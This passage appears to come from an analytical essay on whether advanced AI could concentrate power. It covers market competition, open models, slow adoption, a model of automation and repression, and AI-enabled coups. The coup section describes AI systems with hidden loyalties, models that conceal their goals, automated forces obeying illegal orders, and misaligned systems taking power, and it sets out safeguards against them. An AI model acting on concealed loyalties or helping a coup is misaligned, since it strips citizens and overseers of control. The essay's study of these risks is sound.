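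A competitor also doesn't have to match the world's best model. It can do what Goldstein and Salib call fast following, which means offering a model about as good as the leader's was six months ago, for a fraction of the cost. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million after two years and about $16 million after four.

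Returns to computing power also diminish steeply. Suppose using ten times as much computing power in training cuts a model's error rate by a fifth. A model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then make only a quarter more errors than the leader's model. The leader would need about 1,300 times its current computing power to halve its model's error rate.

The best-known fast follower is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

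Network effects could also produce a monopoly. A popular chatbot collects more data from its users, which could make it better and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less than it once seemed to, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress depends on the quality of those problems, and training too much on users' preferences can make a model worse. OpenAI found this in 2025, when one of its models became excessively flattering. Past leads haven't been secure either, since OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had plenty of money and computers.

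In a law-journal article, Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the large technology platforms, which compete with one another and with specialised developers. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models, and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated.

Goldstein and Salib also accept that a company can lack market power and still be powerful in other ways. In one of their scenarios, world output grows by about 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each. Fierce competition leaves each with a profit of only 1%, or $100 billion. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as "immensely powerful". A company that ran a country's police drones, for example, would control them even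 if its profit margin were only 1%.

So competition is a better argument against a single corporate ruler than against rival elites, because four companies of that size, none able to drive out the others, could be the start of a divided order.

### Falling costs and open models

Evidence from 2026 supports Goldstein and Salib on how quickly capabilities spread. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the speed of the decline varies a lot between tasks.

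Open-weight models spread capabilities further, because anyone can download and run them on their own machines. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American companies, from startups to large firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise.

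The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years. That is alarming for anyone worried about Chinese influence, but it also suggests that a government or company would struggle to take capable AI away from everyone else.

Some powerful companies want open models to stay legal. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict such models prematurely, according to the newsletter post *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it gains from having many customers.

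Downloaded models are almost impossible to recall, but a developer can stop releasing new ones. If the few companies that publish the best open models kept their next ones private, by choice or because their governments made them, everyone else would have working models that slowly went out of date.

### Slow adoption

Even people who have a capable model may take a long time to do much with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over decades rather than months or years.

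Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a new capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious harm from the delay. Many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

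The guide also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, but they show how far use can lag behind access.

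If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no elite could automate a whole country's production and administration in a few years, as Apex nearly does. Courts, legislatures, unions and rival firms would have decades to notice and respond. The guide does not predict that they would do this well by default. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes institutions as an important source of stability but says they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

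Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of successful adaptation is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could knock major websites offline. People improved browsers and operating systems, paid for reports of security flaws and got better at installing fixes, rather than restricting computers. Software that finds flaws far faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from it because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

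The AI Futures Project disputes nearly all of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

That concern has become more pressing since 2025. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. People still have to step in often. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet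 do open-ended AI research.

Anthropic's figures count against the argument from slow adoption even if AI never fully automates research, because they show that one highly motivated organisation can reorganise its work in little more than a year. Slow adoption protects people only if it also slows whoever is trying to take power. An elite needs only its own company, ministry or army to adopt AI quickly, not every hospital and school, and its advantage grows if everyone else is slow.

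Military and government bureaucracies may well be among the slowest to adopt AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that someone who wants to cause harm with AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, and the same may be true of a small group planning a coup.

### When the US government overruled Anthropic

In Hadshar's story, the president drops a plan to block Apex's merger because Apex's own models predict disaster. In two real disputes in 2026, the US government did not give way to an AI company.

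The first came after Anthropic launched its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. According to *A week that said a lot about where AI is going*, another newsletter post, the order barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, and applied to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied, and the models returned on 1 July.

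The second dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

Courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next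 Web, 2026) reported that the company had asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

These events count against the idea that AI companies are already too powerful for a government to control. One of the world's leading developers took its best products off the market because a government department told it to. Officials might find it harder to control what a company does with models it never releases. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, and that much AI research could become automated without outsiders knowing.

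The same events also support the worry that power will gather in the executive branch. Anthropic had asked for limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the tools an elite would need to police a country without relying on people who might refuse. A supplier that insists on such limits is a small check on the government, much like a soldier who refuses an order, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting. If a company's influence over its own models is a security risk, the government has a reason to prefer suppliers that keep no such influence.

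The government has also gained power over new models without a law defining the limits of that power. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department then forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. The administration would not say how the framework worked, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

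Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), written the month before the June order. Controls on nuclear weapons have been partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Building AI mostly takes knowledge that is already widespread, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trying to stop its spread would require ever stricter controls on models, research and perhaps researchers. They cite the designation of Anthropic as an early example of such control. In a talk on the 2025 essay, Narayanan said that defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate power in companies and governments.

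They prefer what they call resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids, and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This approach spreads defences across many organisations and doesn't depend on a single authority. They admit that the US government has done little of this work, because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas a president can issue an executive order alone.

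Some history supports this view. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read everyone's private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and the executive branch's own decisions eventually reversed these restrictions. But Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

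In the Anthropic case, the courts remain a real check on the executive, since a California court ruled against the government. But that ruling came in August, after months of dispute, and the appeals court then upheld the other designation. An executive with loyal automated forces might act without waiting for either court to rule.

### The limits of last year's model

Cheap copies of AI models keep power spread out only if having one makes people hard to dominate. Chan and colleagues argue that countries, firms and public institutions can restrain one another only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A follower with a slightly older model might still lose to a leader with more chips, a better unreleased model, or an army.

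Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States already has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which gives its models a lead of about seven months. Falling prices do not close the hardware gap. If both countries run the same free model, and better software lets each chip do 13 times as much work, both have 13 times as many AI workers as before, but the United States still has ten times as many as China. Diminishing returns make it cheap to train a nearly equal model, but they do not shrink the difference in how many copies each country can run.

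Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nobody needs rare materials to download a model, but running hundreds of millions of copies takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make.

A seven-month lead also represents a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully took over AI research and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a follower seven months behind would be missing nearly six years of progress at today's rate. The estimate relies on limited data, and evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress. But it shows how competition could look healthy for years and then fail quickly, since the follower could stay the same number of months behind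 while the gap in ability widened.

Chan and colleagues also recognise that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in areas where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable. Computer security may be one of these areas. A bank with last year's model could find and fix most of the flaws that attackers with the same model would exploit. It would be less safe from a state with a stronger model that nobody else had seen.

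An older AI model is least useful for building armed force. Software can help a small country design drones, but it can't supply the factories, metals and energy needed to build thousands of them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. In that case, nearly equal access to AI would not keep the peace, because the commitment problem would give rivals a reason to attack first.

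## Whether rulers with automated production and armies still need the population

States that feared attack used to need their people's labour, taxes and military service, and often had to offer something in return, sometimes including the vote. If machines can do the work, generate the revenue and do the fighting, rival elites might each decide that they no longer have to offer anything.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age* on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, warns that people might lose their influence over government, even if they still vote, if the state no longer needs them as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Ball describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain between the owners of wealth, the holders of political power and the people. Soldiers and police applied force, officials ran the administration, and taxes on people's wages and production paid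 for it all. Autonomous weapons could let a state use force at home and abroad without willing soldiers. Data centres could supply its revenue, and software could do most of its paperwork.

Democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries that states have existed, so its success may well depend on conditions that automation would remove. But Ball's essay introduces a research programme and offers little evidence of its own. Rulers who could manage without the population might still prefer to treat it well. Their choice would depend partly on how much it costs to keep people content compared with suppressing them.

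### A model of revolt

In *Automation and Repression* (2026), Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr compare those costs using a mathematical model. They know of no earlier economic analysis that combines automation with revolution.

The model economy has capitalists, who own the machines, and workers, who live on wages. Production consists of many tasks, each of which can be done by a machine or a person, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. With 10 units of machinery and 10 workers, the market automates half the tasks. With 90 units and 10 workers, it automates 90%. This level of automation maximizes output, but owners as a group would prefer more. Automating more tasks would shrink the economy a little but move enough income from workers to owners to leave the owners richer.

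Workers can revolt, and a successful revolt takes the owners' capital for good. It succeeds if enough workers join, but nobody knows exactly how many are needed. Each worker has only a rough private impression of how strong the regime is. A worker who stays at home keeps the wage *w*. One who joins gives up the wage and gains a benefit *b* only if the revolt succeeds. The better the wage, the surer of success a worker must be before joining, so fewer join. Leaving aside other costs of revolting, the regime survives with probability

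*w* / *b*

If the wage is worth 60% of what a worker would gain from taking part in a successful revolt, the regime has a 60% chance of surviving.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that *b* grows in proportion to the owners' income per worker, with a multiplier β that measures how strong the threat of revolt is. Under this assumption, automation raises the risk of revolt both by lowering wages and by making the owners' wealth more tempting. Individual firms ignore this risk because their own decisions hardly affect it.

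In the model, a state that acts for the owners as a group can respond in three ways. It can limit automation. According to an old story, the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns, then refused to use it so that the poor could keep earning a living. The state can also tax incomes and spend the money on public services, which workers lose if they revolt. Or it can pay for repression, which reduces a revolt's chance of success to a small fixed number.

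If the state's only option were to limit automation, it would choose the level that maximised total wages. Any extra income for the owners would increase workers' incentive to revolt by the same amount, so the owners would gain nothing from it on average. This result, the most comforting in the paper, no longer holds once the state can repress workers.

### How automation favours repression

Let *s* be the workers' share of national income before tax, *t* the tax rate, and α the value that workers place on a dollar of public services compared with a dollar of income. If the state redistributes, the share of output that owners can expect to keep, allowing for the risk of losing everything, is

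(1 − *t*) × [*s*(1 − *t*) + α*t*] / β

The part in square brackets is what a worker would lose by revolting. As machines take over more tasks, *s* falls, so wages do less to deter revolt and rulers have to rely more on public services.

Repression costs a fixed fraction *R* of output and leaves a chance *q* that a revolt succeeds. The owners can then expect to keep

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *s* − *R*)

Automation makes this number larger, because the owners' income grows as a share of output while the cost of repression does not.

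When machines do everything, *s* is zero. The best tax rate is then one half, and redistribution leaves the owners with α/(4β). Repression leaves them with (1 − *q*)(1 − *R*). So they prefer repression if

β > α / [4(1 − *q*)(1 − *R*)]

In one of the paper's examples, α is 4, β is 3.25, repression costs 65% of output, and a revolt against a repressive state has a 5% chance of success. These values are not estimates for any real country. With them, the switching point for β is about 3.01. β is above that point, so these owners will eventually repress.

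| Workers' share of income before tax | Best tax rate | Chance of surviving with redistribution | Owners' expected share with redistribution | Owners' expected share with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 88% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 49% | 68% | 32% | 24% |
| 0% | 50% | 62% | 31% | 33% |

The table is a simplification because it compares both policies at the same level of automation. In the full model, a repressive state automates more than the market would, and a redistributing state automates less.

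The tax rate rises only slightly down the table, so most of the added cost of redistribution comes from the growing danger that a revolt will succeed anyway. Because repression is so expensive here, owners switch to it only when workers earn less than about 2.5% of national income. If repression cost 40% of output, they would switch when workers still earned about a quarter of national income.

Owners might never switch from redistribution to repression if repression were extremely expensive or the threat of revolt were weak. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only threats too strong for redistribution to remove completely. Under that assumption, their formulas imply that owners who redistribute in a fully automated economy can never expect to keep more than half of output. Reliable repression would therefore have to cost at least half of output to keep them from switching, and countries have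 rarely spent that much on armed force outside a total war.

The second exception, which matters more, is that fairly modest services could keep all workers from revolting if they had little to gain from it. The paper leaves out this case, but extending the formulas to it suggests that complete peace would cost β/α of output. With α at 4 and β at 0.2, that would be 5%, and the owners would pay it if reliable repression cost more.

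Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that firms can invent new tasks for human workers, and find that firms invent too few because they ignore how new tasks affect the risk of revolt. A state acting for the owners would correct this, but it would still switch to repression at the same point.

### Growth and coups

In the dynamic version of the model, owners pass part of their income on to their heirs, so capital builds up and machines take over more tasks. If the threat of revolt is strong, the state represses from the start. If the threat is moderate, the state redistributes at first and switches to repression once enough capital has built up. The state redistributes for as long as it survives only if the threat is weak or repression is very expensive. These results apply when capital keeps growing under either policy.

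Owners may choose repression even though it slows growth, because it makes them less likely to lose everything. In the example with repression at 65% of output, a fully automated economy would grow by about 10% per period under redistribution and 4% under repression, provided no revolt succeeded.

However, a repressive regime isn't permanent in the model. With a 5% chance of a successful revolt in each period, the regime would have an even chance of falling within about 14 periods. The model takes the chance of a successful revolt under repression as given, so it can explain why owners might want to suppress the population but not whether they could do so forever.

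In another extension, the society starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax that the government can collect. Owners can pay the cost of repression to overthrow the government and rule by force. In a fully automated economy, they prefer to do so if the tax rate is higher than

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *R*)

With the values in the illustration, this is 67%. If repression cost only 10% of output, it would be about 15%, which is low enough to endanger almost any welfare state. The model assumes that the owners can carry out the coup and doesn't cover who could seize power or how.

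### Automated forces and rival elites

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that repression has a high fixed cost because it requires an army and security forces that are trained and willing to suppress protests. Their model is therefore about rulers who still need some people to obey them. They say that AI could make repression cheaper and that this would strengthen their conclusion, but they don't include it in the model.

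A fairly direct inference is that an automated army would change the results a great deal. If repression cost 1% of output and never failed, owners of a fully automated economy would keep 99% of output, compared with 31% if they redistributed in the illustration. Repression would be cheaper even where 5% of output would buy complete peace. It might also be hard to see, because few people would start a revolt if everyone knew that the machines could stop it. The owners could then save money on both services and policing.

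This depends on the machines obeying. An automated force that refused unlawful orders could preserve some of the protection that disobedient soldiers have given people.

The model also has a single state that acts for all the owners, and no owner ever sides with the workers. Rival elites could change the outcome in several ways that Acemoglu and colleagues do not consider. An elite that feared its neighbour would build an automated army anyway, and using the same machines to police its own people might add little to the cost. Rivalry would then make repression cheaper. But the neighbour could arm the first elite's population, or attack while the army was busy at home, which would make repression riskier.

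Rivalry also makes slow growth more dangerous. At the growth rates in the example, an elite that redistributed would, after 20 periods, have an economy three times as large as that of a repressive rival that started equally rich. But it would be very unlikely to survive that long, because once its economy was fully automated it would face a 38% chance of a successful revolt in each period. If repression cost little, an elite would not have to choose between safety and growth.

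An elite might also promise its rival's subjects more rights in return for their help, but this is worth doing only if their help still matters. Saboteurs inside the rival's territory could remain useful for some time after ordinary workers had lost their value, though machines might also be good at detecting saboteurs.

The model has not been tested statistically, and the paper presenting it calls for systematic evidence. In the paper's historical examples, governments responded in different ways. When Mexican miners feared losing their jobs to machines, the state repressed them. The American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Brazil combined repression with redistribution when mechanised farming led to protests over land in the 1990s.

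### Evidence from oil states

No country yet has an economy or army that runs without people. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because a government with large oil revenues can pay for itself without taxing many workers. Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies, which political scientists call the resource curse. The usual explanation is that rulers can use the money to keep taxes low and reward their supporters.

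Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that most of these studies are flawed because they compare countries with oil to countries without it. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as their history and institutions, which might explain why some countries remain dictatorships. Haber and Menaldo instead tracked how each country's politics changed as its dependence on resources changed, and found no sign that oil and minerals undermined democracy. The published version, from 2011, used data going back to 1800 and reached the same conclusion. It classified only eight of 53 countries that relied heavily on natural resources as possible cases of a resource curse.

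In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and found that the link between oil and democratisation depended on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below the $100 threshold became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries below it did so at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a $500 threshold, the difference was fivefold.

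These simple comparisons could mislead for the reasons Haber and Menaldo gave, so Andersen and Ross also used Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model, which controls for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. When they allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil strongly held back democracy after that. The result held when they moved the change to any year from 1982 to 1990. They also objected to the count of 53 countries because it had no comparison group. Many oil states had become more democratic, but states without oil had moved further and faster.

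Andersen and Ross make the stronger case because their explanation fits the timing. It suggests that independent wealth protects a government only if the government receives the money. By analogy, a government funded by taxes on data centres might worry less about its citizens, while one whose AI companies kept the profits and avoided tax might still depend on its citizens.

The evidence is much weaker on permanence. It covers only a few decades after 1980, and oil states as a group still became somewhat more democratic in that time. The research is also mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies. Canada and the United States were major oil producers throughout the period and did not become dictatorships. Rulers with oil money also still have to pay human soldiers, who can change sides, so oil states are much better evidence of what happens when taxpayers lose influence than when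 soldiers do.

### Evidence from protests

Research on protest covers the role of soldiers. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compiled data on 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

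One reason they give for the difference is that soldiers and officials find it easier to change sides when protesters are not trying to kill them. The data show large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' obedience, not just individual desertions, in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of full success rather than failure were about 46 times as high when such defections occurred.

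That number probably overstates what defections achieve. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data do not establish the order of events, so soldiers may sometimes have deserted a regime that was already collapsing. The sample may also leave out nonviolent movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them. Stephan and Chenoweth also tested directly whether nonviolent methods made defections more likely and found no significant effect.

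Still, the data imply that an automated army would be harder to resist. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won with the help of mass defections from the security forces, which loyal machines would prevent. The other half won without such defections, and Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may have switched sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. An elite that had automated its administration as well as its army would not have to worry about that either.

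Pressure from abroad might survive automation better. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and by 1980 had destroyed most of the armed resistance there. The independence movement turned to protest. In November 1991, Indonesian troops shot into a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and film of the massacre caused outrage around the world. Indonesia's dictator fell in 1998. The occupation had become an embarrassment and a strain on the economy, and the new government wanted to restore the country's standing abroad, so it allowed a referendum in which almost 80% of voters chose independence.

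Foreign outrage mattered because Indonesia needed other countries' goodwill. An elite with a self-sufficient automated economy might not need it. It might still listen to rival elites because they are armed, but they would have no particular reason to make demands on behalf of its subjects.

### Why rulers shared power

The model of automation and repression assumes that owners make concessions because they fear a revolt. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy arose and lasted, von Knebel (2026) doubts that this fear was the main cause. The review finds more support for other explanations. Governments needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. Industrial economies needed educated workers. Economic growth also tended to reduce inequality, so the rich had less to fear from letting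 the poor vote on taxes.

Countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, but this is weak evidence that fear of revolt does not restrain rulers. Stephan and Chenoweth found that unarmed campaigns succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, so a government could have good reason to fear a population without guns.

The disagreement matters less for the future than for history, because automation would weaken the position of workers, soldiers and taxpayers, whichever of them did most to win the vote. It would also reduce some of the advantages democracies have had over their rivals. The Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy partly because its planners could not process enough information, and AI might let a dictatorship process it much better. Democracies have tended to fight wars with motivated soldiers and good technology, and automated weapons could make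 the soldiers' motivation irrelevant.

von Knebel considers some developments that could favour ordinary people. If autonomous weapons became cheap enough for groups outside government to own, rulers might again have reason to fear their subjects. That would also give dangerous weapons to terrorists and criminals. Citizens who still paid for wars through their taxes would keep some influence too, but this would not help them where machines produced the revenue.

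The review is more useful as a list of mechanisms than as a forecast. It emphasises causes of democracy that automation is likely to affect and mostly leaves out others, such as democratic neighbours and experience of political pluralism. This may make automation look more decisive than it is. A country with strong courts and a habit of peaceful elections might keep them for some time after the economic reasons for them had disappeared. The review also acknowledges that researchers have only small samples because modern democracy is so recent.

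### Comfort without power

A more hopeful view is that this need not hurt anyone, because very rich owners could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost. Some of the rich already favour sharing more. Acemoglu and colleagues quote an open letter from the time of the 2025 Davos summit, in which 100 millionaires described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks".

How easily the owners could afford to keep everyone comfortable would depend on how rich they had become. Giving $50,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, about four times what the world produced in 2022. If the economy were a thousand times larger, the same payments would take only 0.4% of output. An elite that cared even slightly about other people might pay that much, even if it faced no threat of revolt. But an economy growing by 10% a year would need about 73 years to become a thousand times as large.

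Rival elites would find it hardest to support their people in the early decades. When the economy was ten times its 2022 size, the same payments would take 40% of output, and an elite that made them would have far less to spend on its army than a rival that did not. Smaller payments would be easier to afford, and a treaty might require all the elites to support their people. Without a treaty, the elite most willing to pay might be the most likely to lose a war.

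Even a generous allowance would not give people power, because they could get only what the owners were willing to provide. People living on it could not stop a war between elites, choose the next ruler or prevent that ruler from ending the payments. In the model, public services prevent revolt because workers who revolt lose them.

Keeping the population comfortable might even make an elite harder to remove. Von Knebel points to the Gulf states, which provide services to their citizens and remain autocracies, and suggests that automated regimes that do the same could be the most stable of all because they would also have popular support. This is plausible, though outsiders might struggle to tell whether people were content or afraid to complain.

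Ball wants a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate everyone else. Several elites of equal strength would not achieve this by themselves, since they could restrain one another while each ruled its own population as it liked. Their subjects would need a power that the elites could not take back, such as a real veto over the use of the army.

People might also be unable to escape bad treatment by moving to another elite's territory. In the past, a ruler who treated workers badly could lose them to a neighbour who wanted their labour or taxes. A neighbour with a fully automated economy would need neither, and each new arrival would be one more person to support.

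## Whether a few would gain control, and whether one would overtake the rest

People in that position would depend entirely on whoever ran the machines. But a few people would first have to take control of a country, which has been hard so far because generals, officials and judges can refuse to help. If small elites took control of several countries, one might then become so much more powerful than the others that they stopped mattering.

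### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would beat the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

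AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might obey only their leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this to happen by default, because many people will insist that government systems follow the law. They worry more about what leaders might push through under pressure. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy military robots because tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, although the military never decided that they should.

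Hidden loyalties are harder to notice, because an AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly favouring one person or group, as a human spy does. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A whole AI workforce could descend from a few systems, so a single hidden loyalty could reach much further than a spy could. The three writers think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed.

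Exclusive access means a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. It makes the other two problems worse, since a leader with much better AI than the auditors have could hide a loyalty they would otherwise find. It could also become dangerous sooner, because the group would not have to wait for an army or civil service to depend on AI.

Competition between AI companies reduces the risk of a coup but doesn't remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup is much more likely if one AI project is far ahead of all the others. But a president could take over a country with several evenly matched AI companies if enough of the state ran on systems that obeyed the president. A coup would also be possible if alignment were unsolved. The plotter might rely on systems that only seemed loyal, and might hold power until those systems took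 it for themselves.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Several independent groups would test whether the models followed the rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security would have to protect even against a company's own senior executives. Companies would also disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to their best models.

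Governments would require all this by law or as a condition of buying from a company. They would hire technical experts for the legislature as well as the executive, forbid partisan uses of government AI, and make sure nobody commanded enough military AI to stage a coup. The three also advise against a single national AI project, like Project Fortress in the Apex story, unless a country needs one to reduce some other risk.

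Another proposal is for armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 10% with one supplier and 0.1% with three. But with three, the chance that at least one part of the force is compromised rises to 27%. The arrangement is therefore safer only if the loyal parts would step in to stop a disloyal one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. More suppliers would also not protect against a head of state whose orders all the systems openly followed.

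Some of the people who would have to adopt these safeguards are the people the safeguards would restrain. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the existing checks on governments as weak. Contracts often forbid an AI company to keep any of the government's data, so the company can't easily tell how officials are using its models. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to find out. The remaining check is that officials and soldiers might refuse an order or carry it out slowly, and automation would remove that check.

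Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of the safeguards, but argue that nobody could remove all of them alone, and that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know who would benefit from a coup also have good reason to support protections against one. They believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them began at once. Their case is strongest for measures that are in place before anyone has a large lead, since a leader who already had loyal forces could ignore most measures introduced later.

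### Estimates of the risk

If superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, according to nonplus (2026) in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post of 26 November that Forethought's newsletter also carried. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions will hold, such scenarios would contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

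Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. In the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. That figure is low mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it, as the US government showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

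These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. As nonplus says, the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can make the reasoning easier to check, but small differences in judgement multiply. For example, if a route to power has four steps, each with a 40% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole route has a less than 3% chance of success. At 60% each, it has a 13% chance. Few people could say confidently which is closer to the truth. The claim that heads of government are more dangerous than company leaders is probably more reliable than any of the numbers, because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom.

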